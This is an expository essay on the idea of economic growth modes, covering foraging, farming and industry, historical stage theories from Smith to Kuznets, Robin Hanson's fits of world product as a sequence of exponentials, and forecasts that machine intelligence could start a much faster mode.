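# Growth modes: foraging, farming, industry and machine intelligence as successive ways of accumulating and applying knowledge

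## What a growth mode is and what is claimed about it

A growth mode is a long period in which the whole economy grows at a roughly constant rate set by one underlying process. Some economists read human history as a short series of such periods: foraging (hunting and gathering), then farming, then industry, each with much faster growth than the one before. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson put the economy's doubling time at roughly 250,000 years for foraging, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. He also suggested that machines able to do most human mental work would start another, much faster era.

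One explanation for the jumps is that each era had its own way of building up and using know-how. That explanation can be wrong even if the eras are real.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. The yearly gain gets bigger as the total gets bigger, but the time the total takes to double stays the same. The conversion is

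$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx \frac{0.693}{g}$$

where $g$ is the continuous annual growth rate, written as a decimal. An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in 0.693 / 0.03, or about 23 years. Statisticians usually quote growth compounded once a year, which is slightly different. At 3 percent nobody need care. At 30 percent the difference starts to show: growth of 30 percent, compounded yearly, doubles output in 2.6 years, where the simple division gives 2.3.

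Run backwards, the same formula turns the three doubling times into growth rates.

| Era | Rough start | Doubling time | Growth per year | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | 0.0003% | population |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 0.08% | population |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 4.6% | world product |

At the foraging rate, the roughly 4 million people alive when farming began would have added eleven people a year worldwide, too few for anyone to notice. These rates are averages over very long periods that included centuries of boom and collapse.

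### World product, and why population stands in for it

World product is the total value of everything people produce in a year. For a single country this is called gross domestic product, or GDP, which Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) defines as the total value added from producing goods and services. That series starts in the year 1 and corrects for inflation and differences in living costs. Its early figures are reconstructions, because nobody kept national accounts then. According to Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003), the most comprehensive evidence for the centuries before 1820 is on population, and economic growth in that period came mostly from population growth.

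So for early periods researchers measure growth by population. This works only if income per head barely changed, and the usual reason for thinking so goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus. CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, a textbook chapter, sets out the steps. When technology improves, each farmer produces more, and better-fed people raise more children. The land does not expand, so each farmer then has less of it, and output per farmer falls back to where it started. The result is a larger population with the same standard of living as before. Economists call a society Malthusian when population growth absorbs the gains in output and income stays near subsistence.

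The mechanism should also run in reverse, and the Black Death is the standard example. The St. Louis Fed's *From Ye Olde Stagnation to Modern Growth in England* (2023) describes how the plague cut the population much faster than it cut output, which left more for each survivor. England's population regained its old level only around 1600. Output per head showed no clear trend after the plague ended, though on a strict reading of Malthus it should have fallen as the population recovered. Something, perhaps better technique, must have offset the effect of population growth.

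Broader evidence is also mixed. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared pre-industrial societies that differed in land and technology. Those with better land and technology had denser populations but were not significantly richer, as Malthus would predict. But VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* reports that statistical work on pre-industrial Europe gives little support to an iron law by which population changes held wages down. A weaker version of Malthus's claim is enough for measuring world product, because population can stand in for output as long as income per head changed little relative to population.

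The round numbers for farming and industry are based on a series in De Long (1998), *Estimates of World GDP*. De Long took population figures from earlier researchers and income per head after 1820 from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. De Long assumed that this relation also held before 1820 and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth.

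In the resulting figures, population rose about 225-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800, while income per head roughly doubled. Between 1800 and 1995, population rose about sixfold and income per head thirtyfold, so population stops being a usable stand-in for world product at around 1800. From 1950 to 1995, population grew at a rate that would double it every 38 years, while world product doubled about every 15 years.

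De Long's nearly flat incomes before 1820 follow from a Malthusian assumption, so they can't also serve as evidence for it. Changing the assumption has fairly little effect on the doubling times. If income per head was instead constant before 1500, world product in 1500 comes to 49 billion dollars rather than 59 billion, a small change compared with thousands of years of growth. The population counts are the bigger worry. De Long remarked that the published estimates mostly agree with each other, but that this does not make them correct.

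They also show that the "constant" rate is only approximate. World population doubled between 1000 and 500 BC but did not grow from AD 200 to 400. These swings average out over the long run. In a later essay, *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, De Long estimated growth from 3000 BC to 1500 at 8 percent a century, or a doubling every 900 years.

The 15-year figure for industry depends partly on an adjustment by De Long. He multiplied the growth in income per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four, to allow for the many goods that did not exist then, and admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary. Without that adjustment, the doubling time for 1950 to 1995 is about 17 years. The world economy is also growing more slowly now. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026),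 and at that rate output doubles in 22 to 23 years.

### Why knowledge matters for growth

In a Malthusian world, a population can grow by spreading into empty land or by getting more out of the land it has. Getting more usually means knowing how to do something better, and unlike land or tools, the same knowledge can be used by many people at once.

*Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019) reviews the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. The review explains this work by dividing the world into objects and ideas. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use its design at once. Economists call objects "rival" and ideas "nonrival". One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. Once somebody had found the recipe, people could use it to save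 any number of children without having to rediscover it.

The consequence for growth takes two lines. Let $A$ be the stock of knowledge, $X$ all the objects that go into production (land, tools, workers) and $Y = F(A, X)$ the output. For any $\lambda > 1$,

$$F(A, \lambda X) = \lambda Y, \qquad F(\lambda A, \lambda X) > \lambda Y.$$

Suppose $\lambda = 2$. A second factory, built and staffed just like the first, doubles output. It needs its own machines and workers but can use the same blueprints. Doubling the objects therefore doubles output, and doubling the knowledge as well more than doubles it. Income per head can rise with the total stock of ideas because ideas don't have to be divided among the population. Under Malthusian conditions, the same advantage increases the population instead.

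Copying an idea may be cheap, but the idea does no good until several other things have happened.

- Somebody has to find it.
- People have to keep it. Jones gives the example of concrete, which the Romans had and later builders had to reinvent.
- It has to reach other people. Hanson's blog post *Growth Mode Jump Example* describes computer simulations of social learning in which complex skills lasted only where groups had enough contact with one another. The skills of an isolated group tended to decay.
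- People have to put it to use. Parents used to withhold fluids from children with diarrhoea, and a rehydration recipe can't help a child whose parents still do.

A society's knowledge process is how it makes, keeps, spreads and uses improvements. A better plough is an improvement, while a better way of designing ploughs and getting them to distant farmers is a change in the process, which could speed up every later improvement. The knowledge process is therefore a natural candidate for what sets the speed of a growth mode.

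It is only a candidate, though. Writing changed how people kept and spread knowledge about as much as anything ever has, yet in the IEEE Spectrum article Hanson lists it with fire, computers and plastics as far less potent than whatever began farming or industry. In another post, *The Growth Groove Game*, Hanson points out that the earliest known writing appeared well after farming began, and that anyone who credits writing with the industrial revolution has to explain why it did so little for growth over the thousands of years before 1800.

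### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of growth modes tend not to separate three claims. The historical claim is that growth came in a few distinct modes, with quick changes between them. The causal claim is that each mode's speed came from its way of accumulating and applying knowledge. The third claim is a forecast that machine intelligence would start another mode.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tested the claim about the shape of growth by fitting a few exponential curves to a version of De Long's series. The main alternative is a single growth process that has been speeding up all along.

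A good curve fit cannot establish what caused the growth. In a 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson described the growth story as "largely agnostic" about which innovations lay behind the key changes. *The Growth Groove Game* does suggest a knowledge process for each era. Foragers passed on behaviour through culture, farmers shared improved plants and animals, and industrial societies formed networks of experts. But Hanson calls these "best guesses" and invites better ones. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked why the transitions had happened at all and whether the same causes were still operating.

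History can be divided into similar eras by causes other than how people shared knowledge. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) separates a Malthusian age from an industrial one by which input was scarce. In the Malthusian age land was scarce, while the population could always grow. In the industrial age labour is scarce, because it grows slowly while people can accumulate machines and buildings. Technology drives industrial growth in this account, but it doesn't mark the boundary between the ages.

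The knowledge explanation also fits one case poorly. The simulations in *Growth Mode Jump Example* were meant to explain the burst of art and complex tools that appeared in western Eurasia about 45,000 years ago. That burst looks like a real improvement in how people kept and spread skills, but Hanson notes that population growth did not clearly speed up until farming, some 35,000 years later. Perhaps skills had to accumulate before a faster mode could begin, or perhaps farming needed still denser populations.

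The forecast about machines is partly independent of the other two claims. Hanson gave three reasons for expecting faster growth. Factories could turn out machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise human ones. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of machine workers would fall at that pace too. And a faster-growing economy would put more resources into improving computers. The first two reasons are about the supply of labour rather than knowledge, so they could hold even if the knowledge explanation of farming and industry were false.

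The forecast does not depend on the eras either. Yudkowsky distrusted the extrapolation from past modes but still expected technology to advance faster once minds much quicker than human engineers were developing it. Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length on AI and growth, takes a similar position in *A note on historical economic growth*. Most standard growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and production, and Karnofsky treats the historical record as extra support for that argument.

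One can also accept the eras and doubt the forecast. Hanson saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. In a scenario near the low end, drawn from the economist Daron Acemoglu's work, AI adds about 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. On top of that study's trend of 2.07 percent, this would shorten the doubling time of world output from about 34 years to about 32, too small a change to count as a new mode. Near the high end, the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests growth of 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. At 30 percent, output would double every 2.6 years, about six times as fast as the 15-year figure for industry. That is still a much smaller speedup than the one from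 farming to industry, which was about sixtyfold.

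## Earlier theories that divided history into stages

Writers divided history into foraging, farming and industry long before economists estimated doubling times for each stage. Eighteenth-century writers sorted societies by how people got their food. They wanted to explain law, or the advance of reason, and had no figures for how fast any kind of society grew. Writers did not use population as the measure until the 1930s.

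### Livelihood, ideas and ownership

Adam Smith's *Lectures On Jurisprudence* survive in a student's notes from 1762–3. Smith told the class that mankind passes through four ages: hunters, shepherds, agriculture and commerce. He used these ages to explain why property laws differ. Hunters owned almost nothing, so they paid little attention to theft, while the Tartars, who were herders, punished it with immediate death.

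To show how one age leads to the next, Smith imagined ten or twelve people settling on an uninhabited island. They live by hunting and picking fruit until there are too many of them to feed this way, and then they tame animals. When the herds can't feed everyone either, they turn to crops, having noticed that seeds grow better in soil than on bare rock. In time people specialise and trade their surpluses, first with neighbours and then with other nations, and the age of commerce begins.

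Knowledge plays a small part in Smith's theory. He thought herding came before farming because taming animals takes less skill, but he attributed the changes from hunting to herding and from herding to farming to population pressure. He gave no growth rates. In the growth-mode account, the causation mainly runs the other way, since a new way of living lets the population grow faster.

Two French writers put knowledge at the centre of their theories of history. The economist Turgot argued in a lecture of 1750 that speech and writing turn what each person knows into a common stock, which every generation inherits and adds to. The mathematician Condorcet, in *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795), divided history into ten epochs, the last of them still to come. Several begin or end with a change in how people keep or spread knowledge, such as alphabetic writing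 or the printing press. Condorcet was confident that humanity would improve, and *Population, Technology, and the Human Environment* (Kates, 1997) recounts that Malthus wrote his essay on population partly as a reply to Condorcet and other utopians.

The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan came closer to making a claim about growth. *Ancient Society* (1877) divides history into three main stages, which Morgan called savagery, barbarism and civilisation, terms that anthropologists have since dropped. Inventions mark most of the boundaries within and between them: the bow and arrow, pottery, the domestication of animals, iron smelting and the alphabet. Morgan also held that progress had been roughly geometrical, because each piece of knowledge helped people to gain the next. Taken strictly, geometrical progress is exponential growth at a single rate, so all of Morgan's stages would belong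 to one growth mode.

Karl Marx divided history into "modes of production". A mode of production combines the tools and skills people work with and the relations between those who own the land and equipment and those who do the work. One mode has lords and serfs, and another has capitalists and wage workers. Marx expected a mode to give way when people's productive powers outgrew its property relations, so knowledge matters in his theory, but his modes, unlike growth modes, are not defined by growth rates. The two classifications can therefore group the same countries differently. Simon Kuznets, an economist who compared the growth of nations, found broadly similar patterns in Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union. Classifying by growth rate would put all three together, while Marx's criterion would separate the Soviet Union from the other two because its ownership of industry was different.

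### Population as the test of a revolution

The Australian archaeologist V. Gordon Childe took from Marx the idea that changes in production drive history, and added a way of measuring them. In *Man Makes Himself*, Childe (1936) wanted to compare prehistoric changes with the Industrial Revolution without deciding whether either had made people happier. Biologists call a species successful if its numbers rise, and Childe applied the same standard to economies. He counted a change as a revolution if it put an upward kink in the population curve.

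Britain was the model case. In Childe's figures, its population rises from 4.2 million in 1570 to 6.5 million in 1750 and 16.3 million in 1801, which implies a doubling time of about 280 years before 1750 and less than 40 years after it. Part of this acceleration is probably spurious. Kates puts the population of England and Wales at only 9 to 10 million by the end of the eighteenth century, so Childe's last figure must cover a larger area than the earlier ones, perhaps including Ireland. With Kates's number, the doubling time after 1750 is 80 to 110 years, so growth still accelerated, but less sharply.

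Childe named the change from foraging to farming the Neolithic Revolution. There were no population figures to plot for it, and he argued first from the food supply. Hunters cannot increase the amount of game, and if they hunt harder they eventually wipe it out. Farmers can grow more food by sowing more seed, and a larger population gives them more workers. Children are a burden to hunters for years, but even a toddler can help farmers by scaring birds off a field.

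Archaeological evidence seemed to support the idea that populations grew with farming. Old Stone Age tools are plentiful around the old lake in Egypt's Fayum, but they built up over so many thousands of years that few people may have lived there at any one time. A chain of populous farming hamlets then appears quite suddenly along the shore. In Denmark and its neighbours, huge stone tombs appear within a few centuries, some holding as many as 200 skeletons. Across Europe, archaeologists had found several hundred times as many skeletons from the New Stone Age as from the Old, although the New Stone Age lasted less than a hundredth as long.

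The skeletons are weaker evidence than they seem. Those figures imply tens of thousands of times as many skeletons per year, and population probably can't have grown nearly that much. Stone tombs preserve bones well and older bones have had longer to decay, both of which would exaggerate the increase. The hamlets are better evidence, though we can't calculate a growth rate from them. Childe (1950) also reported densities of 30 or more people per square mile among farming peoples on Pacific islands, while the highest recorded in North America before Columbus was just under 2. Farming evidently let the land feed more people, but the increase varied greatly from place to place.

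Childe counted the rise of cities as another revolution, and thought it passed the population test too. But by his count, major advances in knowledge became rarer afterwards. *Man Makes Himself* lists fifteen from the two thousand years or so before the first cities were fully established, including irrigation canals, the plough, the wheel, the sail, copper and writing. For the two thousand years from 2600 to 600 BC, Childe could find only four of similar importance: Babylonian place-value numerals, cheap iron smelting, the alphabet and aqueducts. Iron smelting and the alphabet came from outside the old centres of civilisation.

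Childe gave a social explanation for the slowdown. Before the cities, the people who improved tools and crops were mostly the people who used them. Afterwards, farmers and craftsmen were a lower class who handed most of their surplus to kings and priests. Rulers with plenty of labour had little reason to want labour-saving devices, and scribes valued book-learning above experiment. Childe's count of important advances depends on his own judgement of what was important, so another historian might not see a slowdown at all. But if Childe was right, this helps explain why writing did so little for growth. The people who could write were not the people who made things, so writing knowledge down did not by itself get it to craftsmen.

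### Surges, revolutions and epochs

In a 1960 *Scientific American* article, the ecologist Edward Deevey plotted the whole history of human population on one graph. On an ordinary graph, world population stays nearly flat for ages and then rises steeply. Deevey used logarithmic scales, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, and these showed three separate surges. According to Kates, toolmaking took the population to about 5 million over roughly a million years, and farming then raised it a hundredfold, to about 500 million, in some eight thousand years. The third surge, which began with science and industry, had brought the population to 5.7 billion when Kates was writing.

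Deevey's picture closely resembles the growth-mode scheme, but in it each surge levels off. A new technology raises the number of people the earth can support, population climbs towards the new ceiling, and growth then nearly stops. A growth mode has no such ceiling, and growth continues at its own steady rate until a faster mode takes over. The two readings also lead to different forecasts. Kates expected the present surge to flatten out at a little over 11 billion people.

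Deevey's numbers for farming don't show much of a plateau. A hundredfold rise in eight thousand years means that population doubled about every 1,200 years on average. Deevey put the rise between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago at sixteenfold, or a doubling every 1,000 years. If both counts start from the same point, population then grew about sixfold over the remaining four thousand years, doubling about every 1,500 years. Hanson, who later fitted exponential curves to such data, thought several authors had drawn exponentials on their graphs without realising it. Deevey's surges also prompted an early version of the forecast about machines when, in 1994, Jesse Ausubel and Perrin Meyer speculated that information might drive a fourth surge and raise population tenfold again.

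Neither the graph nor the ceilings explain why a surge begins. The demographer Ronald Lee, whose work Kates summarises, combined Malthus's idea that population moves towards the size that existing technology can feed with the economist Ester Boserup's idea that crowding pushes people to improve their technology. If population settles at a size where people are still improving their methods, growth continues; if not, the society is stuck. Lee speculated that Africa had too few people to be pushed beyond farming with the hoe, and China too many to have a surplus left for investment. Smith's example of the islanders and the growth-mode account would then each give half of the explanation. Kates concluded that decades of study had produced no simple or agreed explanation of the great technological revolutions.

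Carlo Cipolla, an economic historian, reduced the list to two revolutions, agricultural and industrial, in *The Economic History of World Population* (1962). Hanson cites the book for the now familiar sequence of foraging, farming and industry, each growing faster than the last. But for Cipolla, the eras differed mainly in their use of energy. Farmers controlled the plants and animals that captured it, and industrial societies learned to use fuel and engines. Energy and knowledge are compatible explanations, because people had to discover how to do these things, but they involve measuring different things.

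Of the earlier theories, Kuznets's is the closest to the knowledge explanation. *Modern Economic Growth*, Kuznets's 1971 Nobel lecture, defined an "epochal innovation" as a major advance in human knowledge that becomes a dominant source of sustained growth over a long period and spreads to a large part of the world. An economic epoch is the period that such an innovation shapes. Kuznets proposed that the epochal innovation of the period beginning in the late eighteenth century was the use of modern science as the basis of technology.

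Kuznets described how invention could sustain itself. When factories use an invention on a large scale, they produce wealth that can pay for more research. They also produce better instruments and new observations of how materials behave under stress, so a plant works partly as a laboratory. Research then leads to further inventions. But societies had to change their institutions before they could use what was known, because steam power and large plants did not fit with illiteracy, slavery or small family firms.

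Growth rates were central to Kuznets's argument. In the developed countries, income per head had grown by almost 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, so total output had grown by about 3 percent. Kuznets estimated that income per head was growing about ten times as fast as in pre-industrial Europe, and population four or five times as fast. He then mistakenly multiplied these ratios to conclude that total output was growing forty to fifty times as fast, when he should have added the underlying growth rates. His estimates imply that total output grew by about 0.4 percent a year before industry and 3 percent afterwards, which is about a sevenfold increase in the growth rate.

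A factor of seven is far less than the sixtyfold jump between the farming and industrial doubling times, mostly because the baselines differ. The 900-year doubling time for farming is a world average over thousands of years. Kuznets used Europe since the Middle Ages, where growth of 0.4 percent a year means a doubling every 160 or 170 years. The region that industrialised first was apparently already growing several times faster than the average for farming societies. Kuznets recognised this continuity. The lecture described dividing history into epochs as "a complicated intellectual choice" and noted that nearly all the developed countries had been ahead of the rest of the world before they industrialised.

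Kuznets reasoned that growth had changed so much that it must have a new source, and that one could argue this source was science. The hypothesis is reasonable, but because it was inferred from the speed of growth, that speed cannot also be used to test it. The lecture applied the idea only to the modern epoch and did not try to identify or date the earlier ones.

The philosopher Ernest Gellner's *Plough, Sword and Book* (1988) divides all of history into hunting and gathering, farming, and industry, and traces production, coercion and cognition (how people come to know things) through each. In Gellner's account, farmers have to defend their stored food, so warriors come to dominate, while literate priests guard a fixed doctrine. Industrial society depends on open-ended inquiry based on evidence, and people come to expect growth. These eras match the foraging, farming and industry growth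 modes, and the nature of knowledge changes between them, but Gellner's argument is about social order and does not quantify growth.

### Which objections reach a claim about growth rates

Smith's lectures include a case that is hard to fit into a single path for all societies. The peoples of North America grew maize but kept no herds, so they seemed to have skipped the age of shepherds. Smith answered that growing a few stalks behind their huts to season meat hardly counted as agriculture. Later evidence counts against this. Kates dates the cultivation of squash and maize in the Americas to between 8,000 and 6,500 years ago, apparently independent of farming in the Near East and China. There is also no clear evidence of an age of shepherds elsewhere. Childe reported that nearly all the oldest farming settlements in Europe, the Near East and North Africa had kept animals and grown crops together,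 though people who only herd leave little for archaeologists to find.

This is a serious problem for Smith's theory but only a minor one for a claim about world growth rates, because world population is a sum that doesn't depend on which society took which route. Countries also reached modern growth by several routes. In a review essay on Kuznets's 1966 book *Modern Economic Growth*, Richard Easterlin points to Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Denmark, which all grew fast before the First World War by modernising farming, food processing and transport, without copying Britain's heavy industry. Independent origins are even useful for the knowledge explanation, since researchers can compare several cases instead of relying on one.

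Another complaint is that stage theories treat history as a story of improvement. The archaeologist Whittle describes Childe's popular books as optimistic tales of progress, written when the state of the world gave little cause for optimism. The complaint applies less to Childe's measure, population growth, than to his storytelling, because a population can grow without anyone living better. Kates notes that foragers apparently worked less and ate better than the farmers who replaced them. If so, farming was a faster growth mode even though it made people's lives worse. The complaint applies more strongly to lists of great inventions, like Childe's fifteen and four, because historians choose what to count according to their own idea of progress.

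In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow criticized stage theories more broadly. They argued that farming did not commit people to a fixed sequence of villages, kings and states, because many peoples combined foraging with some cultivation for very long periods, changed their social order with the seasons, or took up farming and later gave it up. Childe had already described some mixed cases, including fishing and hunting peoples on Canada's Pacific coast who lived in permanent villages of large wooden houses, and the many farmers who cleared a plot, exhausted the soil and moved on.

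Kates and colleagues found large reversals when they reconstructed the populations of four regions over three to six thousand years: the Nile valley, the lowlands of the Tigris and Euphrates, the Basin of Mexico and the central Maya lowlands. Because they estimated population from pottery, house remains and tax records, they counted only large swings, in which it at least doubled and then at least halved. Three of the regions went through two such swings and began a third. World population shows no swings that large. Its growth rate can stay steady through regional collapses as long as they don't all happen at once, so you can infer very little from it about any one region.

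Mixed ways of living complicate the growth-mode claim in two ways. First, if people combined foraging and farming for thousands of years, growth probably sped up gradually, which is harder to tell apart from a single process that was accelerating all along. Second, people who farmed for a while and then stopped already knew how to farm, so something else must have kept their growth slow, perhaps poor land, enough wild food, or a preference for a different life. The knowledge explanation could still hold if growth depended on a large body of farming knowledge that kept improving and spreading, rather than on the idea of planting seeds. But that is a more demanding claim, and it needs evidence about how the knowledge spread.

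The theories also disagree about the number of stages. Smith counted four stages and Condorcet ten, while Cipolla counted two revolutions. Childe treated the rise of cities as a separate revolution, but the sequence of foraging, farming and industry has no separate stage for it. These disputes are hard to settle by looking for sharp changes in population growth, because the population figures for the disputed periods are themselves reconstructions.

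## Robin Hanson's model of growth as a sequence of exponentials

People who count growth stages by eye can disagree about how many there are, so Hanson tried fitting curves. Other researchers had fitted accelerating curves to the history of population, but Hanson knew of nobody who had fitted a sequence of exponentials to the whole record. His paper went through several versions between 1998 and October 2000, and later writers quote the doubling times from the May 2000 version.

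### The data, and how little of it concerns foragers

Hanson's series has 54 estimates of world product, from two million BC to the end of the twentieth century. Most come from De Long, and Hanson kept De Long's fourfold allowance for goods that did not exist in 1800. Hanson expressed world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence, so the early figures are close to the world's population.

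De Long's three oldest figures came from Deevey's 1960 article. Hanson thought them out of date and replaced them with two newer estimates. One, based on genetic evidence, was about 10,000 people around two million BC. The other, from a separate study, was about half a million at some time between one million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC. The next figure is De Long's 4 million at 10,000 BC.

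The foraging growth rate comes almost entirely from these three numbers. The population grew from 10,000 to 500,000 in 1.25 million years, which is 5.6 doublings, or one every 221,000 years. It then grew to 4 million in 740,000 years, which is three doublings, or one every 247,000 years. The average doubling time over the whole period is 230,000 years.

Much of the apparent steadiness of this rate comes from choosing the middle of a wide range of dates. If the half-million figure is dated to one million BC, the doubling time was 177,000 years before then and 330,000 after, so growth slowed by almost half. If it is dated to 500,000 BC, the doubling time was 266,000 years before then and 163,000 after, so growth sped up by about 60 percent.

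Deevey's figures, which Hanson discarded, imply that growth was accelerating long before anyone farmed. In De Long's table, they give a doubling time of 233,000 years up to 300,000 BC, then 158,000 years up to 25,000 BC, then 58,000 years up to 10,000 BC. The choice of early data affected how many foraging modes Hanson needed. The programmer Hal Finney (2000) quoted tables from an earlier version of Hanson's paper in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a post to a mailing list. In those tables, Hanson needed two modes to cover the foraging era, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. After he changed the oldest data, one mode with a doubling time of 224,000 years was enough. The doubling times for farming and industry hardly changed.

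The genetic study that Hanson relied on could not reject exponential growth among foragers, which is weaker than finding evidence for it. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman fitted an accelerating curve to world product and preferred to exclude data from before 10,000 BC.

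### Adding exponentials together

Hanson's first model simply adds several exponentials:

$$Y(t) = c_1 2^{t/D_1} + c_2 2^{t/D_2} + c_3 2^{t/D_3} + c_4 2^{t/D_4}$$

Here $Y$ is world product, each $D$ is a doubling time and each $c$ sets the starting size of its term. A fast-growing term can be negligible for a long time and then overtake the other terms within a few doublings. A computer searches for the parameter values that bring the logarithm of $Y$ as close as possible to the logarithm of the data. Using logarithms gives a 10 percent error the same weight in 5000 BC as in 1990.

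Hanson reported an average error of 1.8 percent for the model with four terms. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

Hanson presumably measured these errors as a share of the logarithm of world product. They can't be percentages of world product itself, because De Long's series rises by a factor of only 1.7 between AD 1 and 1300, while a doubling time of 860 years gives a factor of 2.8. Any curve with that doubling time must miss at least one of those two dates by more than a fifth, though a miss of that size looks small as a share of the logarithm. The largest errors come from rises and falls lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which the model does not try to explain.

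The comparison with the hyperbola was also somewhat uneven, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers while a simple hyperbola has two or three, and extra numbers nearly always improve a fit. In a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman complained that Hanson's paper, like most of this debate, had no systematic way of weighing fit against simplicity.

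One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, is the largest from 1730 to 1903 but corresponds to no era that historians recognise. A sum of three terms fits visibly worse. Hanson suspected that the extra term was needed only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a simple sum of exponentials allows.

### Letting the old and new modes interact

The second model replaces addition with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

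$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the old mode, $y$ is the new one, and the exponent $a$ controls how they combine. When $a = 1$, the formula is ordinary addition. As $a$ gets very large, $C$ approaches whichever of the two is larger, so the switch to the new mode becomes almost instant. As $a$ falls towards zero, the change becomes more gradual. Hanson combined foraging with farming in this way, then combined the result with industry using a second exponent.

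| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from | Exponent joining it to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

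The CES model also has eight adjustable numbers. Its average error is 1.7 percent, and its total squared error is 8.5 percent smaller than that of the four-term sum. The fit is slightly better, but the two models' estimates of how fast an industrial economy ultimately grows differ by more than a factor of two.

To see what the exponents mean, take the growth rate of $C$. It is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes:

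$$g = w\,g_y + (1-w)\,g_x, \qquad w = \frac{y^a}{x^a + y^a}$$

The weight $w$ on the new mode starts near zero and ends near one. The ratio $w/(1-w)$ equals $(y/x)^a$, so it grows at the rate $a(g_y - g_x)$, and a small exponent $a$ makes the change slow. With the fitted numbers, the weight on farming took about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, which is fewer than three doublings of the farming economy. The weight on industry reaches 10 percent around 1806 and 90 percent around 2234, which is about 430 years, or 68 doublings at the industrial rate.

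Hanson read an exponent above 1 as a sign that the modes are substitutes, which can replace each other. Foraging and farming did compete for the same land and labour. He read an exponent below 1 as a sign that the modes are complements, which make each other more valuable. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better methods. These readings are plausible, but Hanson chose the exponents to match the speed of each transition, so they are not separate evidence of how farmers and foragers, or farms and factories, affected one another.

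The meaning of $x$ and $y$ is also unclear. Finney asked whether agriculture could still be larger than industry in 2000, as the names of the modes suggest. It was not, and Hanson concluded in the May version that much of the non-farming economy must belong to the "old" mode. Even this reading is hard to reconcile with the formula. When $x$ and $y$ are equal and $a$ is 0.094, the total is $2^{1/0.094}$, or about 1,600 times either one, which would be impossible if they were the outputs of two sectors that add up to world product. The terms are better understood as growth processes whose combined effect is far larger than either would have alone.

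To identify the process behind industrial growth, Hanson looked for something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the whole economy did. One candidate was the number of scientific journals, which had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. Hanson took this as weak evidence that networks of experts set industry apart. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so some measure of science was likely to fall within a range as wide as 6 to 15 years.

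### Forecasting the twentieth century from 1900

Hanson checked the models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting the growth in world product over the next hundred years. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold rise, compared with the actual 37-fold rise in the series. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020. It estimated the final industrial doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson inferred that the model estimated growth rates better than dates.

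Both forecasts were better than a simple extrapolation. World product grew by about 2.7 percent a year from 1875 to 1900, and a century at that rate would have produced a 14-fold rise. Both models predicted faster growth than that.

Still, Hanson made these forecasts in hindsight. De Long had estimated incomes before 1820 from a relation that partly used twentieth-century data, and Hanson could see the whole series when choosing the form of the models. The allowance for new goods also helped the forecasts. Without it, De Long's figures show a 19-fold rise after 1900. De Long spread the allowance evenly, so it doubled measured growth in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Any curve fitted to the nineteenth-century doubling would tend to continue it into the twentieth.

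### A next doubling time of weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that its jump in speed would resemble an earlier one. He had two earlier jumps and added a third from animal evolution. Over the past 550 million years, the size of the largest animal brain doubled about every 34 million years. If brain growth counts as the mode before foraging, growth sped up by factors of roughly 150, 250 and 140 at the transitions to foraging, farming and industry. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

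Hanson remarked on how precise this estimate was, but by the same method the four-term sum gives doubling times of 0.05 (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson's first public announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), had given a similar range, from one month to four years. So the narrow forecast of weeks depends on preferring a model that fits only slightly better, and on a 6.3-year doubling time that the world economy has never reached.

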